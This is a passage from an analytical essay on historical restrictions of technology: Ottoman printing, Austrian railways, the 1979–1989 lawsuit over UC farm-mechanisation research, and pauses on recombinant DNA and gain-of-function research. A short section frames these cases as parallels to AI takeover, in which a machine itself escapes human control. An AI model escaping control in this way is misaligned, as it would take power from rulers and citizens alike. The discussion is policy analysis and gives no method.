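Enforcement is also a factor in the model. Officials can check a typeface more easily than they can read every book, so a ban on Arabic letters would have been easy to enforce, and it would have left Jewish and Armenian printers alone. In western Europe, where more than 110 presses were running by 1480, kings already relied less on the Church for legitimacy, and a printer in trouble could move to another state. The sultans adopted firearms quickly because guns helped their soldiers win territory and collect taxes. Coşgel and colleagues explain the licence of 1727 by arguing that corruption and nepotism had by then discredited the religious establishment, while provincial notables had become an alternative source of support.

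This is a better explanation than a general Muslim hostility to new things, which cannot explain why the Ottomans adopted guns. But nobody can measure *γ* for a fifteenth-century sultan, and Coşgel and colleagues cite no document in which a sultan expresses this fear. The English diplomat Paul Rycaut wrote in 1668 that the Ottomans prohibited printing because learning would endanger their government, but he was hostile to them, and in the same passage he also gave the scribes' livelihood as a reason. Murad's decree of 1588 also fits the theory poorly, because it protected the trade in imported Arabic books, and a book printed in Rome could undermine a religious teacher as much as one printed in Istanbul.

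### Demand, type and scribes

Leber doubts that the sultans needed to stop anyone, because imports could meet what little demand there was. The Medici press in Rome published Arabic editions of scholarly works in the 1590s, and an eighteenth-century inventory still listed 810 unsold copies of Avicenna's medical treatise and 1,967 of a commentary on Euclid. The French scholar Antoine Galland saw an Istanbul bookseller struggle to sell the printed Avicenna even though manuscripts of the same work sold for far more. Poor quality probably put off some buyers, since European editions of Arabic texts were often full of errors.

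Müteferrika's sales were slow but respectable. Sabev estimates that the press printed about 9,700 copies of sixteen works, and an inventory taken after Müteferrika's death listed nearly 3,000 unsold. He had therefore disposed of about two-thirds in 17 years, at prices few people could afford. His dictionary, for example, cost as much as a horse. Coşgel and colleagues reply that weak demand reduces the gain from printing but doesn't eliminate it, and that Qur'ans would presumably have sold well. Low demand is therefore a good explanation for the lack of secular printing but a poor one for the exclusion of religious books.

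The difficulty of Arabic type explains less. Letters in Arabic script join and change shape, so a printer needs many more pieces of type. But Italian printers were printing with Arabic type from 1514, and a Christian press in Aleppo did so in 1706. Müteferrika claimed that earlier Ottoman plans had failed because nobody knew the craft, yet he got help from Yona, a Jewish printer and typefounder who already had a press in Istanbul.

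The scribes' opposition is the explanation best supported by people who were there. Marsigli said that the Turks did not print because they wanted to protect their copyists, whom he numbered at an improbable 90,000. The traveller Jonas Otter, who knew Müteferrika, thought that piety was a pretext for excluding religious books and that the real aim was to leave the copyists some work. On this account, the scribes were economic losers, like the ribbon weavers. Their interests are hard to separate from those of the clergy, because scholars and students of theology also copied books. Rulers may have given way to both groups, and the 1727 exclusion of religious books fits either motive.

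Printing remained rare after the licence. Between Müteferrika's death and the end of the century, Istanbul's presses produced only 16 more books. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real beginning of printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire to the nineteenth century. The government allowed books on Islamic subjects from 1802, but they made up only 22 per cent of the books published in the first decade after 1831, when the industry finally grew. So the earlier exclusion of these books can't explain the small output on its own, and demand probably mattered more than the law.

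That also makes it difficult to say how much harm suppression did. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* attributes part of the long-run harm of Ottoman rule in central and eastern Europe to the late spread of printing, which held back education. Even if this is right, much of that harm may have come from a lack of buyers and the scribes' resistance rather than from the sultans' restrictions.

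### Francis I and the railways

Francis I had strong reasons to fear revolution. The French executed his aunt, Marie Antoinette, in 1793, and he went to war with France repeatedly between 1792 and 1814. In *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoglu and Robinson write that his government banned new factories in Vienna in 1802 and kept out new machinery until 1811, and that he rejected a plan for a railway "lest the revolution might come into the country". Factories would have concentrated poor workers in the capital, and railways would have helped people and ideas to travel. Coşgel and colleagues cite an earlier study by Acemoglu and Robinson that includes Austria-Hungary among its examples of rulers who blocked development because they feared losing power.

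Writers also often cite the reformer Robert Owen, who recalled a conversation with Friedrich von Gentz, an aide to the Austrian statesman Metternich. Gentz told him that the government did not want the masses to become wealthy and independent, because it could not then govern them, according to Owen's account, published in 1857, about forty years later. Like Francis's remark about revolution, this is evidence of an attitude at court, not of a policy.

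The government's decisions about railways were more favourable. In 1824, under Francis, it granted the engineer Franz Anton von Gerstner a privilege (an exclusive right for a fixed term) to build a line between Budweis in Bohemia and Linz. The line opened in stages and reached Linz in 1832. It mainly carried salt, in wagons pulled by horses, so a nervous emperor could have accepted this railway and still refused steam.

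Francis died in March 1835. A year later his son Ferdinand granted the banker Salomon Rothschild a privilege for a steam railway running north from Vienna, and its first trains ran in 1837. Germany's first steam line had opened only in December 1835. Even if Francis did block steam railways, he can hardly have delayed them by more than a few years. Rothschild also got his privilege without a revolution, while Metternich was still chancellor. In 1841 the state decided to build the main lines itself.

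The factory ban is better evidence of suppression than the railway policy, but it covered one city and lasted about a decade. Neither policy shows that the Habsburgs kept industry out of their empire.

### Control by whom, and over what

If Francis did fear railways, he feared what his subjects would do with them, since neither a locomotive nor a printing press has aims of its own. A ruler who "loses control" in this sense loses power over other people, which makes him a political loser, though his subjects may gain. In an AI takeover, by contrast, the technology itself would escape control, and both the ruler and his subjects would lose power.

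The two fears call for different restrictions. A ruler who fears only for his own position can accept a technology once people he trusts control it. Ahmed III licensed a court official and appointed the proofreaders, and the Habsburg state went on to build its own railways. But if the danger is that nobody can control a machine, putting the government in charge does not remove the danger. An official who warns of an AI takeover but exempts the state's own systems may therefore be more worried about rivals than about AI itself, although he could also believe that the state would take greater care.

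Neither case supports a much stronger conclusion than this. The Ottoman case cannot show that a ban on a technology held for two and a half centuries, because there may have been no such ban, and the Austrian government approved railways, so fear of revolution did not keep them out. In both cases, the evidence that rulers were afraid comes largely from foreigners or second-hand remarks, while the surviving licences and privileges show what governments were willing to permit.

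## Farm machinery research at the University of California, 1979–1989

During the Depression, governments again restricted machines to protect jobs, as town councils had once done for ribbon weavers. In July 1933 Hitler's government limited the use of machines in the German cigar industry, which still employed many people to roll cigars by hand. In the United States, the National Industrial Recovery Act of the same year let industries write codes that had the force of law. The cotton textile code limited how many hours a week mills could run their machines and required owners to get approval before adding new ones. Protecting jobs was only part of the reason. Mills were already making more cloth than they could sell, and established firms did not want new competitors. The Supreme Court struck the codes down in 1935.

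The restrictions described above applied to deployment. In 1979, lawyers for Californian farm workers targeted research instead, asking a court to stop the University of California from spending public money on inventing labour-saving machines. Within months, the US Secretary of Agriculture said that federal money should not fund such work either. This is the clearest case of a government opposing research because it would eliminate jobs, although it was an input restriction that applied only to public money.

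### A machine and a tomato to suit it

The dispute centred on tomatoes grown for canning. Hand pickers can take the ripe fruit and come back later for the rest. A harvester cuts the whole plant and shakes the fruit loose, so the tomatoes have to ripen together and survive the shaking. An early machine from the university's Davis campus crushed them. Jack Hanna, a plant breeder there, had been trying since 1942 to breed a firmer tomato, at first in secret because he did not know what his colleagues would think.

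The engineer Coby Lorenzen led the work on the machine. According to Invention & Technology, his colleague Steven Sluka added a device in the late 1950s that separated the fruit from the vine, and a farmer who had hosted a successful test persuaded the Blackwelder company to manufacture the design. The machine and the new tomato were useless without each other, and developing them together took a public university with both engineers and breeders.

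Growers had little reason to buy a harvester while they could hire braceros, Mexican men whom the government admitted for seasonal work under a programme that ran from 1942 to 1964. Choices (2012), an agricultural economics magazine, reports that manufacturers sold 75 harvesters in California in 1964 and 250 in 1965, enough to pick about a quarter of the crop. Within five years, machines were picking 95 per cent of it.

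The early harvesters still carried a dozen workers to sort the fruit, but the machines cut harvest labour per ton by 60 per cent, and later models cut it much further. Three agricultural engineers, Yoav Sarig, James Thompson and Galen Brown, gave figures for the whole period in a 1999 conference paper published by the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration. California's output of canning tomatoes rose from 2.3 million tons in the early 1960s to more than 10 million, while the labour used fell from 13.5 million hours to about 3.8 million, a drop of about 94 per cent per ton. Output grew about fourfold, but it would have had to grow roughly fifteenfold to keep the same amount of work.

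It is harder to say who lost that work. Martin (1985), in *Western Farm Labor Issues*, put the harvest workforce at 44,000 in 1963 and about 8,000 in 1983. But more than 85 per cent of the 1963 workers were braceros, who would have lost their jobs when the programme ended even without the harvester. At most 6,600 of the 1963 workers were not braceros, fewer than the roughly 8,000 people employed in 1983. Most of the 1983 workers were Mexican-American women and their children, who sorted tomatoes on the machines. Martin, an economist at Davis, concluded that the harvester had arguably created jobs for American workers.

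His comparison of the two years is fair, but it leaves out what growers would have done without the machine. They would have needed tens of thousands of new pickers, and some of those jobs would have gone to people already living in California, probably at better wages. The sorters' jobs were not secure either, because, according to Choices, high-speed electronic colour sorters arrived in the mid-1970s. But a larger crop needed more cannery workers, and for that reason Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* treats the net effect on farm labour as unknown.

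### What the harvester was worth

Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, estimated that the gross social return (before subtracting the workers' losses) on the money spent developing the harvester was about 1,000 per cent. They found that the return would still have been highly favourable if the displaced workers had received compensation for their lost wages.

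If a machine costs $1 million to develop and saves $10 million a year, the gross return is 1,000 per cent a year. If the displaced workers lose $6 million a year in wages, society could compensate them in full and still have $4 million left, a net return of 400 per cent a year. The net return depends heavily on the wage loss, which ranges from very little for a picker who soon finds similar work to all future earnings for one who never works again.

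Nobody compensated the pickers. Schmitz and Seckler explained that the workers had no organisation, so they did not demand compensation. Many economists count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do. The harvester passed this test easily, but that did not help the workers who received nothing. Ruttan, in *Technical Change and Innovation in Agriculture*, agreed that the gains were large enough to cover the losses, and thought the failure to pay was especially unfair because the losers were typically poor and the winners relatively well off.

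Consumers benefited most from mechanical tomato harvesters. In *Economic Impacts on Consumers, Growers, and Processors Resulting from Mechanical Tomato Harvesting*, Kim, Schaible and colleagues compared California's tomato industry from 1960 to 1977 with simulations of it without harvesters. They put the benefit to consumers at $297 million to $733 million, and the benefits to growers and to canning companies at about $70 million to $197 million each. The canners did well because there were few of them, so they could pay growers less than they would have in a competitive market. Earlier estimates had mistakenly credited this gain to consumers, which inflated the consumers' benefit by about a quarter.

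These figures leave out the displaced workers. The low estimates assume that, without the harvester, growers could have kept hiring as many pickers as they wanted at existing wages, and the high ones assume that wages would have doubled. The harvester was therefore worth most if pickers were about to become scarce, which is also the case in which pickers lost the largest pay rise because of it.

The estimates also attribute the harvester's whole benefit to the research, as if nobody else would have invented it. Ruttan reports that some observers believed Blackwelder would have developed an effective harvester by the early 1970s without the university. If they were right, public research brought the machine forward by less than a decade. That was still worth a good deal, but it would make the university less responsible for both the savings and the lost jobs than either side assumed.

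### The farm workers go to court

The harvester had been in general use for about a decade before the dispute went to court. By then the university was working on machines for lettuce and wine grapes, and the United Farm Workers, led by César Chávez, had become a political force. Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* reported that at California Assembly hearings on the university's budget, a union spokesman, Michael Linfield, objected to spending taxpayers' money to put more people out of work. He asked for a moratorium on labour-displacing research, pending studies.

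Chávez made the union's case in *The Farm Workers' Next Battle*, published in The Nation in 1978, and wrote that farm workers called the machines monsters. The union had asked the university's governing board, the regents, to join it in requesting an independent committee to study how the research affected farm workers. The university's vice president for agriculture replied that the university "does not decide public policy or compensate losers". Chávez objected that these "losers" had never had any say.

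In 1979 California Rural Legal Assistance, a legal aid group that received federal money, sued the university on behalf of 19 farm workers and the California Agrarian Action Project, which campaigned for small farms. The group said that new tomato, grape and lettuce pickers would put 120,000 farm labourers out of work, according to TIME's *Rural Luddites*. It asked the court to halt publicly funded mechanisation research until someone outside the university could review whether each project served the purposes Congress had set. Its definition of mechanisation included new crop varieties, herbicides and better ways of moving boxes, as well as machines.

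The lawyers alleged that this research displaced workers, drove out small farmers, raised food prices, made rural towns worse places to live and undermined farm workers' unions. They also accused several regents of having financial ties to companies that benefited from it.

Martin thought the evidence for the first five charges was weak. For example, the number of tomato farms fell by 36 per cent between 1959 and 1978, but it had fallen by 63 per cent between 1945 and 1964, mostly before growers had harvesters. He blamed the unions' troubles on the arrival of undocumented workers, not on machines. The plaintiffs also claimed that the harvester put 3,500 growers out of business, although by one count California had only about 1,070 tomato growers in 1964. But his defence on prices is not very convincing. He pointed to the rising popularity of pizza and pasta, which could explain why tomato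 prices held up but doesn't show how much of the savings reached shoppers.

The university asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had a lawful right to choose its own fields of research. In February 1980 Judge Spurgeon Avakian refused. Lindsey (1980) reported for the New York Times News Service that the judge found the allegations of outside influence on the university's research serious enough for a trial.

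### Bergland's policy

The farm workers also had an ally in Bob Bergland, President Jimmy Carter's Secretary of Agriculture. Around the beginning of 1980, he told reporters in Fresno, California, that he would put no federal money into "any project that results in the saving of farm labor". The Christian Science Monitor's *US farm aid to be steered clear of mechanization trend* placed the remark about a month before his speech of 31 January. The engineers' 1999 paper dated it to 1979 and quoted it slightly differently.

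Bergland's speech to his department's scientists on 31 January was more careful than the remark, which would have ruled out most farm research if taken literally. He said it was "difficult, if not impossible" to justify federal funding for machines that might damage the soil, pollute, displace willing workers or reduce competition. The rule he announced applied to research whose major effect, other things being equal, would be "the replacing of an adequate and willing work force with machines". A machine for a crop that nobody wanted to pick would still qualify for funding, as would one with large enough other benefits.

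The rule would still have been hard to apply, because officials would have had to judge a machine's effects before anyone had built it. Work on the tomato harvester began about 12 years before the first commercial models, in 1950, when growers had plenty of braceros and nobody could have known that the bracero programme would end in 1964.

Bergland said that USDA would concentrate its $1.3 billion research budget on subjects such as controlling pests with fewer chemicals and getting nitrogen to crops without artificial fertiliser. Newspapers at the time described this as a plan and did not list any cancelled projects. He had little time to carry it out, because Ronald Reagan replaced Carter in January 1981. That month USDA published *A Time to Choose*, a report on the structure of American farming with chapters on public research and farm labour.

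Growers reacted angrily. The American Farm Bureau Federation, their main lobby, warned that without machines tomato growing would move to Mexico, where labour was cheaper, and Americans would lose jobs. Charles Hess, the dean of agriculture at Davis, said that the world needed more food. An officer of the California Farm Bureau was calmer, telling Lindsey that the university received only $2 million a year in federal money for mechanisation, a "pittance" compared with rising wage bills, and that private companies would build the machines anyway. The union had just won raises of more than 40 per cent, to $5 an hour for basic work, which gave companies a reason to build them.

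### What the courts decided

Rulings in 1985 removed the five charges about the effects of mechanisation from the trial, and the court dropped or dismissed the claims about the regents' finances. By the time the case came to judgment, only the claim under the Hatch Act remained. The Act is an 1887 federal law that funds agricultural research stations in each state. Under the Act, this research should promote efficient production as well as "a sound and prosperous agriculture and rural life". The plaintiffs argued that the university had to check whether its projects served those purposes.

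In 1987 Judge Raymond Marsh agreed, ruling that Congress intended small family farmers to receive "primary consideration" and also meant the research to help consumers and maintain employment. The Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research* reported that he gave the university 90 days to produce a plan and expected annual progress reports for five years. The federal government provided only about $4 million of the university's $116 million farm-research budget, but that money supported 528 of its 1,327 projects, so the order could have affected a large part of the programme.

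The order required a review process and did not forbid any particular project. The Los Angeles Times still wished, in its editorial *Setback for Research*, that nobody had brought the case. It sympathised with the plaintiffs' complaints about the tomato harvester but feared that the ruling, even if legally sound, could do more harm than good.

The university appealed and won in May 1989. In *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California*, Low (1989) held for a unanimous three-judge panel that the Hatch Act did not require such a review. The phrase "small family farmer" appeared neither in the Act nor in the record of its passage. Congress had said in another law that farm programmes should not put family farms at an unfair disadvantage, but that law only required the Secretary of Agriculture to report on the matter each year. When Congress wanted research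 for small farms, it had passed a separate law to fund it.

Low also relied on the principle, then part of American law, that where a statute was silent, judges should accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency in charge of it. The Department of Agriculture had approved the university's procedures and every project that used Hatch Act money. The federal government had taken the farm workers' side under Bergland, but its lawyers now filed a brief supporting the university.

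No court ruled on whether the research had harmed farm workers. Low pointed out that the trial court had made no finding on this, and he declined to turn the case into a debate on national farm policy. Outside court, the plaintiffs did gain a Small Farm Center, which UC Davis says bad publicity forced the university to create in 1979.

### Whether the research shrank

The 1999 paper by Sarig, Thompson and Brown makes the strongest claim that the campaign succeeded. They write that Bergland's policy gradually ended public funding for research on harvesting machines, until the Department of Agriculture had one poorly funded project left. They add that much of the expertise disappeared and most new research took place abroad. The university won, but Martin told CapRadio that young engineers and plant scientists saw that labour-saving work would be controversial and "was not going to help their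 career".

The engineers wanted the funding back, and their publisher wanted to show that farms could manage with fewer immigrants, so both had an interest in the answer. The engineers also wrongly stated that the lawsuit's requirement for a public-interest reviewer had survived, although the appeal court had thrown out the whole judgment. They counted only one remaining project, but without a count from 1979 this cannot show how far the research fell.

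General budget cuts probably don't explain a decline before 1999. Gulf Times reports that public spending on American farm research was about $5 billion in 2020, roughly the same as in 1970 after adjusting for inflation, and had fallen by about a third over the previous two decades. Spending must therefore have risen by about half between 1970 and 2000. If harvesting research shrank while total spending grew, someone chose to fund other research instead, and Bergland's policy and the lawsuit are plausible reasons.

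But cheap labour probably did more than the lawsuit or Bergland's speech to slow the spread of machines. The engineers themselves wrote that growers had a good supply of workers between 1980 and 1995, many with false papers, and so had no need to change. Martin made the same point in 1985 and dated the slowdown to the 1970s, before either the lawsuit or the speech. When Florida's orange growers ran short of pickers and faced Brazilian competition in the 1990s, they paid for harvester research.

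Grapes and lettuce, both named in the lawsuit, provide a rough test of how the campaign against the university affected mechanization. By 1999 machines picked nearly all of the grapes grown for wine and juice, while workers still cut lettuce by hand. Bruising matters less for grapes that will be crushed than for lettuce, which shoppers will not buy bruised. The engineers called this kind of damage the main obstacle to machines for fresh produce. More public research might have overcome it, so the campaign may have delayed a lettuce harvester, but it did not stop growers from adopting machines that already worked.

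The farm equipment industry was also spending far more on machinery research than the university was. Ruttan cites an estimate of $225 million a year in the late 1970s, more than a hundred times the university's federal mechanisation money. Most of this presumably went into tractors and other machines that could be sold nationally. The market for machines for California's fruit and vegetables was much smaller, which was the usual argument for public funding. A cut in public research therefore mattered most for the crops that employed the most hand labour, as the farm workers' lawyers had presumably hoped.

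### Whom public research should serve

The farm workers objected to paying taxes to a university that was developing ways to replace them, for the benefit of growers who could have paid for the research themselves. They were not asking for a ban on machines. Private companies have no duty to consider the people they displace, but Congress had given public research stations a duty to rural life as a whole. William Hoerger, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that small farmers needed help with management, finance and marketing, not machines that cost $175,000 each. On this view, every research budget favours somebody, so a university that lets scientists and their industrial partners choose the research is not neutral.

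The university's lawyer, Gary Morrison, answered that letting outsiders direct research would politicise it. Defenders of the machines could add that the jobs at stake were not very good. Picking was exhausting work that lasted a few weeks at a time, and Martin's survey of Californian farm workers in 1983 found average pay of $5.15 an hour and long spells of unemployment. Holding back machines to preserve such jobs raises food prices for everyone, and poor households spend the largest share of their income on food.

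Restricting machinery research would also have been an inefficient way to protect farm jobs. Martin noted that weedkillers and bulk handling had probably displaced more workers than harvesters had, because farms used them on almost every crop. For this reason, the lawyers defined mechanisation broadly enough to include plant breeding and forklifts, but that definition covered much of agricultural science. Average farm employment in California stayed at 200,000 to 220,000 from 1960 to the mid-1980s because growers planted more fruit and vegetables as they mechanised, although hours of work fell by 30 per cent.

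The case for compensating workers was much stronger than the case for stopping the research. Schmitz and Seckler estimated that the gains from the tomato harvester were much more than enough to cover the pickers' lost wages. But the university said compensation was not its job, and no other public body took responsibility for it. The workers and their lawyers could not make Congress set up a fund, so they targeted the research budget, which a court or a cabinet secretary could restrict. Unions that now seek protection from AI have generally tried to limit layoffs and deployment instead.

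Federal policy has since shifted towards supporting mechanisation. The Specialty Crop Research Initiative, the main federal programme of research grants for fruit, vegetables and nuts, includes improved mechanisation among its purposes. In July 2025 Congress raised the programme's guaranteed funding from $80 million to $175 million a year from the 2026 fiscal year, although only part of this goes to automation. The Trump administration was cutting other agricultural research at the time. Growers can no longer count on a steady supply of immigrant workers, so a machine that replaces pickers is now less likely to put willing workers out of a job.

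## Recombinant DNA and dangerous viruses: research paused for safety

Unlike a tomato harvester, a bacterium or virus can multiply and spread until nobody can contain it, so a mistake in one laboratory could harm people everywhere. Since the 1970s, this possibility has repeatedly led American scientists and officials to pause biological research. These pauses are the closest historical parallel to restricting AI research out of fear of a takeover.

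Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. A bacterium that takes up this DNA copies the foreign gene each time it divides, and may also make the protein the gene encodes, such as human insulin.

Biologists usually worked with *Escherichia coli*, which Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* describes as perhaps the best-understood species in the world. The laboratory strain did not cause disease, but its relatives live in the human gut. Some biologists worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could leave the laboratory inside a researcher, settle in other people and give them cancer, though in 1974 nobody knew how likely this was.

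### Scientists ask for a moratorium

Biologists who had heard about the technique at a conference in 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, to look into the danger. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed his own tumour-virus experiment because colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, one type involved animal tumour viruses and the other could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique and were asking for limits on their own work.

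No official ordered the pause and nobody faced a penalty, so it was not yet government suppression. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone complied. That can only be true of laboratories that worked openly. The Soviet Union was then setting up a secret biological weapons programme that relied on genetic engineering, and the journal letter requesting the pause would not have stopped it.

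The moratorium lasted until an international conference at Asilomar, in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. The National Library of Medicine says 150 scientists attended, while Time says 134. The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk, but that a few kinds of experiment were too dangerous to attempt. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This made agreement easier, but it also meant the experts chose which dangers to discuss.

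### Containment levels and the Cambridge moratorium

In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. They combined physical containment, which had four levels, with biological containment, which used weakened bacteria and had three. P1, the lowest physical level, was an ordinary laboratory with good hygiene. P3 required air to flow into the laboratory rather than out of it, and P4 required the airlocks and sealed cabinets that researchers use for the deadliest viruses. The middle level of biological containment allowed no more than one bacterium in 100 million to survive outside the laboratory.

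Two barriers are much safer than one if they fail independently. If one bacterium in 10,000 escapes from a laboratory and one in 100 million of those survives, only one in a trillion does both. The guidelines required both barriers to be stronger for experiments thought to be more dangerous. Experiments with genes from humans and other primates needed either a P4 laboratory or a P3 laboratory with bacteria that had passed extra safety tests. The guidelines also prohibited a few experiments.

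The NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants. A version is still in force, and NIH (2026) describes it as a condition of funding for the institutions it supports. Private companies generally followed the rules, but no law required them to.

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, thought the guidelines were not enough. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked why a university should run such a risk in a crowded city. He had been quarrelling with Harvard for years, so safety may not have been his only motive, but several Harvard biologists also opposed the laboratory. In July 1976 the council imposed a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and later extended it. It also appointed a review board of residents who did no such research.

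The board heard from both sides and in January 1977 recommended letting the work proceed with a few more precautions than the NIH required. The council wrote the recommendations into law in February, about seven months after the moratorium began. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the city's ordinance also applied to private companies. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology firms, moved to Cambridge a few years later, and the city became one of the industry's main centres. The moratorium therefore did no obvious lasting damage to research there. The ordinance may have attracted companies, because they could see in advance what the city would accept.

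### How the rules loosened, and what they cost

Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 to regulate the research, but none passed. Biologists, including some who had supported the moratorium, lobbied against them. By then they had better evidence that the work was safe. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that June, specialists in infectious disease concluded that adding foreign genes was very unlikely to turn the laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ, because it had lost too many of the traits needed to colonise people.

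NIH scientists also tested the original fear. A mouse tumour virus proved far less infectious when bacteria carried its genes than on its own. Critics rightly objected that one virus in mice could not represent every possible experiment. But the result went against the prediction that had caused the most alarm, and years of work in many laboratories had produced no known illness from recombinant organisms. The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

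The guidelines hindered some researchers in the race to make human insulin. Work with human genes required such strict containment that Walter Gilbert's Harvard team took its experiment to a military laboratory in England in 1978, where it failed because of contamination. The Californian company Genentech won the race that year with a gene that chemists had synthesised, because the strictest rules did not apply to it. The guidelines therefore favoured a private firm and a different technique, but they did not stop the invention.

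The US government approved Genentech's insulin in 1982. Even if the restrictions delayed it by a year or two, most patients could use insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime. Research on cancer viruses may have suffered more, because the strictest rules applied to it for longer. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later considered the moratorium a mistake. His view was reasonable in hindsight, but the experiments that supported it came after the letter.

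### Why restraint was workable

In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders mostly knew one another. A scientist who broke the moratorium could hardly have published the results without colleagues noticing. Most of these laboratories also depended on NIH funding, so the agency could enforce its guidelines without police or a new law.

There was also little money to lose. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* noted that the techniques had no practical application yet. Genentech was not founded until 1976. If the question had come up five years later, when investors were already waiting for recombinant insulin, the participants would probably have found it harder to agree.

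Scientists had asked for the restrictions themselves, which helped because they knew which experiments to single out and could not easily dismiss the rules as the work of ignorant officials. They also had a selfish reason to cooperate, since visibly regulating themselves might persuade Congress not to impose its own rules.

But the restrictions could end mainly because the fear behind them was specific enough to test. Researchers could find out whether a weakened bacterium survived in the gut, or whether a virus gene inside it caused disease, without risking the catastrophe people feared. The two sides could therefore agree on what evidence would justify relaxing the rules. This has mostly not been possible for research on more dangerous viruses.

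### The pause of 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research changes an organism so that it acquires a new ability or improves an old one. Most of it is harmless, but experiments that could make a germ deadlier or help it spread are disputed. The dispute became public in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported altered bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in flu research. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause, but it lasted a year.

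In 2014 government laboratories had a series of embarrassing accidents. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. Neither incident involved gain-of-function research, but both weakened the argument that good laboratories do not make serious mistakes.

That October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers to pause existing work voluntarily. Francis Collins, the NIH director, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the NIH had then exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS work aimed to develop animals in which to test treatments. The government thus wanted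 nearly half of the halted projects to continue, which suggests that its first definition of what to pause was too broad.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review of proposed experiments that might create a more dangerous potential pandemic virus. A panel considered whether the scientists could answer their research question more safely and whether the expected benefits justified the risk. The panel met in private, and the public learned only in 2019, from journalists, that it had approved further bird flu work by Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups.

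By 2021 the panel had reviewed only three projects. Dangerous proposals may have been rare, but funding officials also decided which proposals the panel saw. They did not refer a grant that funded bat coronavirus research in Wuhan, China. After the COVID-19 pandemic began there, critics cited the grant as evidence that an agency should not decide whether its own projects need outside review.

### The order of May 2025

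The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed a White House order to replace it, titled *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). He directed agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and to suspend it elsewhere, at least until a new policy was ready. Officials had 120 days to write one.

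The NIH began suspending projects that summer. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for HIV and tuberculosis research, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. The NIH's deputy director had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic, because it usually spreads slowly and doctors can cure most cases. But the order's definition included making a germ resistant to useful drugs, and drug resistance is one of the main problems in treating tuberculosis. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology wrote to the NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions would make the country more vulnerable to infectious disease (ASM, 2025).

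The deadline passed in September without a new policy. Opponents of gain-of-function research were also unhappy. Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised the NIH on the drafts, calling the delay "very disappointing". The government approved the new policy, United States Government (2026), on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and released it eight days later.

The new policy bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible germ or the return of an extinct one. If such an outcome is possible but the risk is not substantial, a single independent body must review the project before an agency can fund it. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first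 explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

Scientists must judge their own proposals first. If they fail to recognise and report prohibited work, they may lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work falls outside the rules. A cautious scientist therefore has good reason to avoid borderline projects, even useful ones.

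*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, argues that the policy replaces several complicated rules with one clear standard and is not meant to impede basic research. But the standard is not very clear, because it depends on predictions about society as well as biology. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was intended to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

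The ban applies only to federally funded research. The 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded work within 180 days, but the 2026 policy leaves that to a working group and acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation. The policy also doesn't ban purely computational work, such as using AI to design a new organism, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that officials would monitor AI in biology instead.

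Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspended projects would stay paused until the agency had issued detailed guidance and the review body existed. The policy sets the deadline for guidance at 120 days (17 November 2026) in one passage and 180 days in another. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, still described the projects as paused and included no such guidance. The suspension should have ended in September 2025 but had by then lasted more than a year longer, mainly because the government was slow to meet its own condition for ending it.

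### Why an absence of accidents settles little

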